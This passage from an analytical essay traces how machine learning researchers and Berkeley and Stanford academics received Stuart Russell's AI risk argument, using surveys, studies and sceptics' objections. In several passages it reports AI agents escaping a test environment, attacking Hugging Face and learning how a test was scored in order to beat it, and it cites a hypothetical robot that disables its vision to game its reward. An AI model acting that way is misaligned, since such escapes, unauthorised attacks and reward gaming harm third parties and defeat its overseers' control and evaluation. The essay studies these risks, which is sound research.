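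Karnofsky may also have gone a little too far in the other direction. A field can lack the expertise to settle a whole question and still have expertise on important parts of it. He changed his mind about tools partly because he learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning. Agents then looked easier to build than he had assumed, and it seemed very hard to see how an AI system reaches its decisions. Computer scientists know much more than philosophers about these technical matters, but being a computer science professor at Berkeley is not much help in judging what governments and companies would do with such systems.

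Karnofsky acknowledged that professors were not the only reason he changed his mind. He had also come to think more highly of effective altruists and of speculative, long-term projects. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, though he considered his social circle a relatively minor influence. MIRI's former director, Luke Muehlhauser, was by then a GiveWell analyst. An outsider could reasonably suspect that the funder had mostly absorbed its friends' views and found a professor to confirm them, and the record does not rule this out. But Karnofsky had known people in this community since 2007 and had resisted their arguments for years. He moved towards their views after his team had spoken to computer scientists and he had seen how AI researchers responded to Bostrom's book.

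Open Philanthropy might well have funded work on AI risk without Russell, since Karnofsky already thought the subject important in 2010 and had several other reasons to reconsider. But it could hardly have founded CHAI without him or someone very like him. The CHAI grant was worth almost as much per year as MIRI's entire 2014 revenue, although Karnofsky thought nobody had clearly put more thought into the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Russell could offer a funder a place for the subject in a leading computer science department, which Bostrom and MIRI could not.

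## How machine learning researchers responded

Foundation staff and reporters relied on Russell's reputation because they could not check his argument. Machine learning researchers could check at least the technical parts, so they needed his reputation less, and their reaction is better evidence of whether the argument was good.

### "Good old-fashioned AI"

David Krueger, who later wrote the research agenda on human extinction with Andrew Critch, went into AI to join the deep learning boom that began in 2012. In recollections published in 2026, he wrote that when Russell started to speak out about the danger in 2013, Krueger hoped this would end the claim that no serious person was worried. But people in his part of the field dismissed Russell as a researcher of "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. Strictly, the term means programs that reason with symbols and handwritten rules rather than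 learning from data, but Krueger's colleagues seem to have used it for nearly everything older than deep learning.

The label did not suit Russell especially well. Much of his research concerned probability, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng had published early algorithms for inferring what an agent wants from its behavior. But deep learning researchers thought their methods had made much of the older field obsolete, so having written its textbook earned Russell little credibility with them. They listened to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who Krueger recalls all played down the danger at that time. People in the field distinguish several kinds of "AI expert" that newspaper readers group together, and Russell's endorsement counted least among the researchers making the fastest progress.

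By 2016 most of the open mockery had stopped. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would call this cool and start talking about their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a cult member, politely changing the subject before he could explain his beliefs. His colleagues had accepted AI risk as an acceptable research topic but felt no need to find out whether he was right.

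Krueger is one witness, writing about ten years later, and he campaigns on the issue. People may also have been more polite to his face than elsewhere. He credits the change in 2016 mostly to a technical paper and a conference workshop, discussed below, rather than to Russell.

### A list of worried experts and a poll of sceptical ones

Advocates outside the field made more use of senior names. In May 2015, Scott Alexander responded on his blog to claims that AI researchers were unworried, with a list of some who had expressed concern. He listed Russell first and mentioned his prizes and textbook. The list also included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

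One name was enough to refute the claim that no expert was worried, and Alexander's list had several. Because he had picked the names by hand, the list could not show how common the worry was. He ended by suggesting that the two sides hardly disagreed about what to do, since both wanted a few bright people to start on preliminary work and neither wanted to panic or ban AI research.

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI published a poll of AAAI fellows, who are mostly senior researchers, in an MIT Technology Review article called "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". He asked when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 193 fellows he polled, 80 replied. None of them chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25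 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November. They mainly objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive and then drawn a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. A fellow who expected it to arrive in 2050 and kill everyone would have counted as support for the headline. Dafoe and Russell also pointed to an earlier survey, which Bostrom had used and Etzioni had criticised, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

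The reply's criticism of the headline is correct, but the poll is still informative. Its response rate of 41% is about twice that of any survey described below, and its respondents were of roughly Russell's rank. A quarter of them thought superintelligence would never come. Someone who believes that has a good reason to ignore how to control it, so the neglect Russell complained of was partly a disagreement about the future of the technology.

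### Four surveys and one argument

The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four waves of the same survey, sent to people who publish at leading AI venues. One block of questions presents the danger by quoting Russell's 2014 comment on Edge, with his name attached. In the passage, he summarizes his argument about incomplete objectives and stresses that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness".

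AI Impacts then asked whether this argument "points at an important problem". The five possible answers ran from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field". Respondents also rated how hard the problem was, and how valuable it was to work on it today compared with other problems in AI.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
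| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Venues whose authors were invited | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Russell's problem is "very important" | 34% | 37% | 41% | – |
| It is "among the most important" | 5% | 21% | 13% | – |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | not asked in this form | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |

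Researchers took Russell's argument more seriously in 2022 than in 2016. The share who rated the problem very important or higher rose from 39% to 58%, then slipped to 54% in 2023. The share who called it unreal or unimportant fell from 30% in 2016 to 18% in 2022. The comparison ends in 2023 because Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey wave, covers the findings on extinction and timelines but not those on Russell's argument.

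Far fewer thought the problem was a good one to work on. In 2016 only about 8% said it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and 63% said it was less valuable. By 2022 the figures were 27% and 40%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) again found that most respondents did not consider the problem more valuable to work on today than others, although a majority considered it harder than most. A commenter on the blog thezvi suggested that researchers may think alignment is intractable, at least for now. Successful scientists generally choose problems they have some way to attack, so they could sensibly call a problem important without working on it. This would also explain the polite response Krueger got from strangers at conferences.

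AI Impacts ran the fourth wave of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. In one question, it asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

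The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the typical researcher need not have become twice as worried. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump this much when a small share of respondents raise their answers. In 2023, by AI Impacts' own summary, between a third and a half of participants had already given 10% or more, depending on the question, and one version already had a median of 10%. Concern probably did grow over the following year.

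Researchers also worry more about other AI risks than about extinction. In the 2024 wave, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry when they could answer in their own words. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry mostly about deepfakes.

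Concern also did not lead researchers to agree about policy. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace grew from 5% to 9%.

### Whether the sample exaggerates the concern

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not take part in its survey. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, the figures are too high. Headlines about the 2023 wave reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey overstated the danger.

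Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, defended AI Impacts' survey method. AI Impacts wrote individually to every author it could reach, paid respondents, sent many reminders and kept the topic vague in the invitation. Half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation before they read anything about extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people could have quit partway through in disgust. Grace also noted that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people usually get a response rate of around 10%, and that the rival survey of 4,000 researchers got 4%.

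In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one contributor noted that the largest differences in response rates between groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were about 1.5 to 1. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as unworried ones, and a survey found 40% worried, the true share would be about 31%. If they were less likely to respond by the same factor, it would be 50%. A bias of this size makes the exact percentages uncertain, but it would not reduce a large worried minority to a very small one.

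A constant bias would not create a trend. For changing bias alone to explain the rise from 39% to 58%, the response rate of worried researchers relative to unworried ones would have to have more than doubled between 2016 and 2022. Overall response rates did fall between the waves, so the bias may have changed somewhat, but a change that large seems unlikely.

Chance is also unlikely to explain the 19-point difference between 2016 and 2022, despite the small samples. According to Grace, AI Impacts shows most of its questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. If a fifth of respondents saw Russell's argument, that would be about 70 people in 2016 and 150 in 2022. Random groups of those sizes would differ that much less than 1% of the time. The four-point fall in 2023 could easily be due to chance, or to inviting authors from four more venues.

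A harder problem is that respondents may have given the questions little thought. Another commenter on thezvi suspected that most people spent less than 30 seconds on any question. The answers about timing suggest something similar. In the 2024 wave, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. Different definitions explain some of that 56-year gap, but surely not all of it. Researchers who answered this loosely about jobs may not have thought carefully about extinction either.

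Even a perfect sample would not show the effect of Russell's endorsement. The first wave came three years after he began his campaign, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Everyone who saw his argument also saw his name, so nobody can separate their effects. AI Impacts could have measured the effect of his name by removing it for a random half of respondents. Each wave also had different respondents. The field grew quickly, and many of those who answered in 2022 were students or not yet in AI when Russell started speaking. Some of the rise may come from newcomers who never held the old view, rather than from researchers who changed their minds.

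*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' extinction question. The researchers caution that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. In Goldman's terms, such a model is close to a guru's follower, so its 10% estimate adds very little to what the polled researchers had already said.

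### The same passage in two other studies

Vael Gates and Collin Burns used Russell's Edge comment, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in their pilot study *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). In the study, 28 researchers, drawn at random from authors at three major machine learning conferences, rated eight introductions to AI risk on how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

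Russell's comment ranked fifth. *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by Berkeley's Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first, followed by a talk by Gates, an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman and a piece by John Schulman of OpenAI. Work by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, both of Open Philanthropy, took the bottom two places. Field attributes the preference for technical material written by machine learning researchers to Gates's interviews, but it comes from this much smaller study.

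Steinhardt was much less famous than Russell, but he had the right background and began from how engineers already think. He describes engineers as starting from failures in existing systems, and a more philosophical approach as starting from the limit of very advanced ones. He then argued that engineers should take the philosophical approach more seriously than they do. Russell's piece was eight years old by then and did not discuss modern language models, so its age may have hurt it as much as its style. With only 28 readers, the middle rankings could also have come out differently. Still, if eminence were what persuades machine learning researchers, Russell should have placed higher than fifth, since he wrote their standard textbook.

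Field found a more favourable response to Russell a few years later. Readers rated his passage the most plausible and convincing of the four in that experiment, though it had weaker competition, since none of the others was by a machine learning researcher writing for colleagues. After the reading, agreement with statements about AI risk moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this part of the study, about 22 for each passage, so it could have detected only a large effect.

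Field's other results concern what experts know. The respondents, about a tenth of those he emailed, were mostly academics.

| Statement | All who agreed | Academics' mean (1–5) | Safety researchers' mean (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
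| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |

At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements, because 77% and 43% add up to 120%. They saw the danger as a legitimate concern that deserved researchers' attention, but thought other people exaggerated it. The AAAI panel had reached a similar conclusion in 2009.

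Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary. Sixty-three percent had never heard of, or knew only by name, "instrumental convergence", the usual term for Omohundro's point about self-protection and resources. (Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, which Field's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

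Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data are consistent with this, since respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less inclined to think the risks overstated, but the correlation is weak (−0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers). It could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms than people who find the premise silly. The safety researchers in the sample, most of them from a fellowship on AI risk, would strengthen the correlation by themselves, because they know the terms and worry about the risks.

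### A research agenda without extinction

Krueger credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from June 2016, with changing the mood. None of its six authors was a professor. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI, while Steinhardt and Paul Christiano were students at Stanford and Berkeley.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five ways a machine learning system could cause an accident, using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might disable its vision. It cannot ask its owner about every object it finds, so it needs a way to learn from occasional advice. While trying out new mopping strategies, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. And habits it learned in a factory might be dangerous in an office.

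The first two problems apply Russell's argument about incomplete objectives at a scale small enough for a graduate student to run experiments. Amodei and his colleagues mentioned that some people worried about extreme accidents from superintelligent systems, but they thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking such scenarios, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. A reader could therefore take up the whole agenda while thinking Bostrom was a crank. *Concrete Problems* gave researchers more to work on without asking them to accept Russell's claim that their field had defined its task wrongly.

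Conference workshops helped in the same way. Krueger remembers the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference taking place in 2016. A workshop provides the kind of meeting place that Frickel and Gross think a new movement needs, and it puts the subject on the official programme, where a supervisor can see it.

These causes were connected to the endorsements. Steinhardt and Christiano had signed the 2015 letter that Russell helped write, Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy on AI, and Musk's grants through FLI paid for workshops. Russell's support may have made it easier for younger researchers to publish on the subject without embarrassment. But they were already interested, and their paper succeeded with readers who had been calling Russell old-fashioned.

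### Language models and the timing of the change

An alternative explanation for the change in attitudes is that AI got much better. Krueger himself thinks that large language models showed the whole field that the problems were real, which Russell could not do. The surveys only partly support him, because much of the change came too early for those models to have caused it.

AI Impacts ran its second wave in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then the share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety research had already risen from 48% to 69%, and it has hardly changed since. Most of that rise may have happened before GPT-3, the first language model to attract wide attention. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Dafoe co-wrote, reports a survey from September and October 2019 of 524 authors from two leading machine learning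 conferences, about two thirds of whom wanted more priority for AI safety. The two surveys are only roughly comparable, because the 2019 questions were worded differently and "safety" can also mean things like a self-driving car braking in time.

That timing fits the endorsements, grants, workshops and *Concrete Problems*, which all came between 2013 and 2019. It also fits some technical breakthroughs, such as the program AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. The survey results are not enough to separate the possible effects of these developments.

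The effect of language models is clearer in the answers about dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for machines that outdo people at every task moved twelve years closer, after moving only two years in the previous six. Over the same period, researchers' views on the importance of Russell's argument stayed about level, perhaps because those open to persuasion already accepted it. The higher estimates of extinction risk came in the next survey wave, in December 2024.

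Researchers have since had much more to react to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a later investigation found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could beat it. This resembles the robot that shuts its eyes, and people can find it worrying without relying on a professor's judgment.

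The only poll of researchers taken after that incident ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, when the website Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same poll and puts the share who would slow or stop this development at more than half. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. The poll cannot extend the trend because it had so few respondents and its questions differ from those AI Impacts uses.

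Interviews suggest that academics are now more cautious than company researchers about dramatic forecasts. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews that a team from a Berkeley alignment training programme held with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers came from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from universities including Berkeley and Stanford. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth, the scenario Good had described in 1965. Company researchers can see systems that outsiders cannot, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on the technology being as powerful as they say.

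## Faculty who say the danger is remote or wrongly described

Some of the best-known academic sceptics are Russell's colleagues at Berkeley or their former students at Stanford. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has catalogued objections like theirs. His *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) compares people who deny the risk to people who deny climate change, on the grounds that both go against a scientific consensus. But his evidence for the consensus includes open letters with thousands of signatures, which show little about what the signatories believe, and he admits that evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker than evidence about present ones. The sceptics' arguments therefore need to be answered on their merits.

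### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the most quoted objection in an interview in early 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a terrible problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could usefully work on it yet.

Ng gave his reasons in the rest of the interview, reposted as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He saw no realistic path from the software people were then writing to software that turns evil, and he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had read more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people, so he concluded that people must learn in a very different way. When the interviewer asked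 about the next 40 years, Ng did not answer directly. He later said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and added "I don't know".

A year later, he told a conference that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to serve on one (Fortune, 2016). He had served on the AAAI panel on the subject in 2008–09.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replied in 2019 that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought the comparison with Mars was false. Nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. A better comparison, in his view, would be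 a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

Russell's reply is a good answer to the claim that the danger is too distant, and Ng's own uncertainty strengthens it. If safe methods would take 30 years to develop, someone who waits because they are 90% sure that dangerous AI is further away than that accepts a 10% chance of starting too late.

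The reply is less effective against Ng's other claim, that nobody knew how to work on the problem productively, because astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path and would know what they had to deflect. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a sharper version of Ng's point from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing specific safeguards for human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The paper answers that AI safety researchers have published a great deal, but the number of publications doesn't show that such early work is useful, which is what Littman doubted.

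There is better evidence that early work was useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a system could learn a task from people's judgements of which of two attempts was better. Companies later used this method to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions. So at least one piece of safety research, done within about two years of Ng's remark, proved useful for systems that did not yet exist. Other work from the time has transferred less well, such as the off-switch theorem, which does not directly apply to language models.

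Ng was arguably right that progress would require new ideas, but one of the most important, the transformer, arrived in 2017. Today's language models use this type of neural network and translate very well. They still need far more text than a person does, so Ng's observation about human learning holds, but it was a poor guide to how soon machines would catch up.

In late 2023 Ng reported in his newsletter that he had tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave the model a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and reminded it that people cause them. The model did not use the function. This is mildly reassuring about that model and that request, but it is weak evidence about more capable systems or about harmful steps that are less obvious than nuclear war.

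Events since then have weakened the claim that there is no path from ordinary software to harmful behaviour. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and nobody had ordered them to, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The models were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards. The incident therefore does not show how an ordinary product would behave, but it is an example of a system taking serious unauthorised actions without turning evil in any sense Ng had in mind.

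### Three reports from Stanford's hundred-year study

Eric Horvitz decided that the AAAI panel's questions were too large for a single study and proposed one that would last a century. Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014. According to the study, known as AI100, a standing committee now recruits a new panel every five years.

In September 2016, the first panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It added that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to in the near future.

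Stanford hosted the study, but none of the report's 17 authors was a Stanford professor at the time, so it was not a statement of the Stanford faculty's opinion. The only author from Berkeley was AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies.

In an email to a reporter, reproduced by gotcha!, Russell agreed with the panel's main finding that AI was not an imminent threat. He objected to the panel's statement that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". He later compared the statement to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure, and complained that the panel had given no argument or evidence for it.

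That complaint is fair, but Russell also exaggerated a little. The panel said "probably", and it was writing about robots. He believed that serious AI researchers had never before publicly called human-level AI impossible. But in a 2016 poll by Etzioni, who helped write the panel's report, a quarter of the AAAI fellows who responded expected superintelligence never to arrive. The panel's view was evidently more common than Russell thought.

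Littman chaired the second panel, which reported in 2021. Gillian Hadfield, who directed an institute on technology and society in Toronto, told ActuIA (2021) that the first report had addressed risks only briefly and that the new one showed "a much greater concern". But the concern was mainly about a different kind of risk. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* describes a turning point when people had to pay attention to everyday uses of AI and to its abuse.

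The third panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published its report on 10 November 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main conclusions. One is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", and the panel discusses the Hugging Face incident. This is a large change of tone from 2016. But none of the twelve conclusions mentions extinction, so the report does not count as an endorsement of Russell's position.

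The 2016 finding that AI posed no imminent threat has held up, since ten years have passed without a catastrophe. The panels did worse at predicting how fast the technology would advance. Infobae reports that the new panel admits its predecessor did not foresee ChatGPT and expects its own report to be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) gives one good argument for doubting that the danger is near. It attributes nearly all of the past five years' progress to training models with more data and computing power, and its panel thinks this method is reaching its limits because good data is scarce and the costs are becoming prohibitive. If so, we can't assume that progress will continue at the recent pace. But researchers in the field have previously underestimated how far the method would go, and Wooldridge was due to discuss why in a talk about the report.

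Some people now make predictions at the opposite extreme to Ng's. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would matter greatly, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. He was apparently reacting to a still unverified claim to have proved a famous mathematical conjecture, and his forecast is no better tested than Ng's was.

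### Whether new abilities arrive without warning

A surprise like ChatGPT matters more if dangerous abilities can appear just as suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described "emergent abilities", which larger language models have but smaller ones lack, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If the ability to write malicious software can appear this way, a company could train a dangerous system without expecting to.

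Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford challenged this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many of the sudden jumps came from how researchers had scored the models. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p. If the examiner gives credit only for a perfect answer, the average score is p¹⁰.

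| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, but in the right-hand column the model seems to have no ability for a long time and then to acquire it quickly. A short test makes the change look even more sudden, because a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question perfectly will usually score zero on 100 questions.

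Schaeffer and his colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many symbols were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, came from two scoring methods that give no partial credit. By choosing a strict enough scoring method, they produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it before.

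The paper is good evidence that some of the surprises were avoidable. It does not show, or claim to show, that larger models lack the abilities. The harsh score is sometimes the one that matters. For example, a cyberattack with ten necessary steps fails if any one of them fails. By the table's figures, a model that improves from 80% to 95% on each step goes from succeeding about one time in nine to succeeding more than half the time. The victims would experience this as a sudden change, although a developer who had measured each step separately could have seen it coming.

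Later research has supported part of the argument. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Stanford's Tatsunori Hashimoto found they could predict several supposedly emergent abilities fairly accurately from the performance of weaker models. A Berkeley team led by Charlie Snell gave small models extra training on a task. This made the ability appear earlier, which helped the team predict when larger models would acquire it without that training.

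Other results went against the view that jumps in model performance come from the choice of metric. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models by how well they predicted text, instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain level, and then they improved. This happened even with scores that gave partial credit, so the metric cannot explain every jump. In 2024, Schaeffer found that results on multiple-choice tests were still hard to forecast, because a model's score depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one.

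Gradual progress can therefore give developers a warning, if they know which ability to measure. Russell's argument doesn't depend on abilities appearing suddenly, but gradual progress would give people more time to notice and correct a badly chosen objective.

### Jordan on infrastructure

Michael Jordan thinks the debate starts from the wrong picture of AI. In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he described an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist noticed white spots around the fetus's heart, took them as a sign of Down syndrome, and put the risk at 1 in 20. The test that could settle the question had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

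Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done a decade earlier with a lower-resolution machine. He concluded that the spots in the newer machine's images were probably noise. The couple refused the test and had a healthy daughter. But other parents around the world were receiving the same advice, and he estimated that some babies had died needlessly.

The harm in this story came from a badly designed system of machines, data and people, not from a superintelligence or a machine with aims of its own. Jordan wanted an engineering discipline for designing such systems, as civil engineering is for bridges. He called them "intelligent infrastructure" and distinguished them from "human-imitative AI", which he thought was a very long way off and not needed to solve the problems of intelligent infrastructure. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), he again objected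 to using human cognition as the standard for the technology. He argued that much of human intelligence is social, so designers should combine computing with economics and aim at the welfare of everyone who takes part in a system.

Russell can accept most of this. One of his own examples, the social media algorithm that learns to get more clicks by manipulating what its users want, is infrastructure in Jordan's sense. They disagree about where the fault lies. Russell would change the machine's objective, while Jordan would change the incentives and information of everyone involved, though a designer could do both.

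Jordan's view that human-imitative AI is far away has become harder to defend since 2018. His view that it is the wrong goal does not depend on how capable the systems are. But if companies pursue that goal anyway, his view offers people little protection from the machines those companies build.

### Gopnik on cultural technology

Alison Gopnik rejects the picture of AI as a mind for a different reason. In March 2025 she published *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* in *Science* with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. The paper compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number that anyone can use, and a language model does something similar with what people have written. On this view, asking whether a model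 will seize power makes no more sense than asking whether a library will.

Gopnik's experiments with children give the argument some empirical support. In one task, she and her colleagues asked participants how they would draw a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses, or a round-bottomed teapot, which they could trace around. Children and adults mostly chose the teapot. The language models of 2023 did so less often, apparently because they relied more on which words go together than on what the objects can do. The paper's title ends with "(yet)", which leaves open the possibility that later models might do better.

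Two other Berkeley professors have raised related doubts about machines and the physical world. At a Stanford workshop in 2021, Jitendra Malik called large language models "castles in the air" because their language was not connected to perception or action. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots have far less training data than language models, whose training data would take a person about 100,000 years to read. He therefore expects useful general-purpose robots to take much longer than enthusiasts claim. Neither argument was specifically about extinction, but both are relevant to it because a machine that can't run a power station or repair a computer depends on people and would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

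One possible reply is that a system can do great damage through computers alone, or by paying and deceiving people to act for it. The Hugging Face attack, for example, required no robots. The shortage of robot data is therefore a reason to expect some kinds of catastrophe to come later, but less of a reason to dismiss the others.

The comparison with markets and bureaucracies also offers little comfort. Both have done enormous harm without having minds, and people have found them hard to shut down. Gopnik and her colleagues know this and want social scientists to study how large models will change society. Their theory is more useful for predicting the kind of danger than for estimating how much of it to expect.

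Since the teapot experiment, companies have also begun connecting the models to tools and letting them act for long periods towards a goal. Gopnik could correctly reply that the goal still comes from people and the skills from human writing. But the printing press never carried out actions such as break-ins, so older technologies like it are an incomplete guide to this one. The panel led by Wooldridge also lists mathematics and software development among the fields that AI is transforming, although people had thought them beyond its reach. This makes it harder to describe the models as mere summaries of what people already know, even if they started that way.

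### Searle on motives

The Berkeley philosopher John Searle denied that computers have any motives. He was best known for the "Chinese room", a thought experiment from 1980. A man in a room who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. People outside think he understands the language, but he doesn't. Searle argued that a computer running a program likewise manipulates symbols without understanding them.

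Searle applied this to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a 2014 review, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, in the New York Review of Books. A person adding two numbers is thinking about numbers, while a calculator only goes through electrical states that people interpret as addition. Searle thought a computer likewise has beliefs and desires only in its users' interpretation. He concluded that superintelligent computers would not set out on their own to destroy us, because they would have no desires to act on. But he could easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone in sight.

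This concession matters because the danger Russell describes also starts with a person programming a machine. In his version, the programmer gives the machine an incomplete objective without asking for any deaths. For Russell, an "objective" is just whatever the system's choices tend to maximise. A chess program takes its opponent's queen, whether or not it wants to, because the move leads to positions with higher scores.

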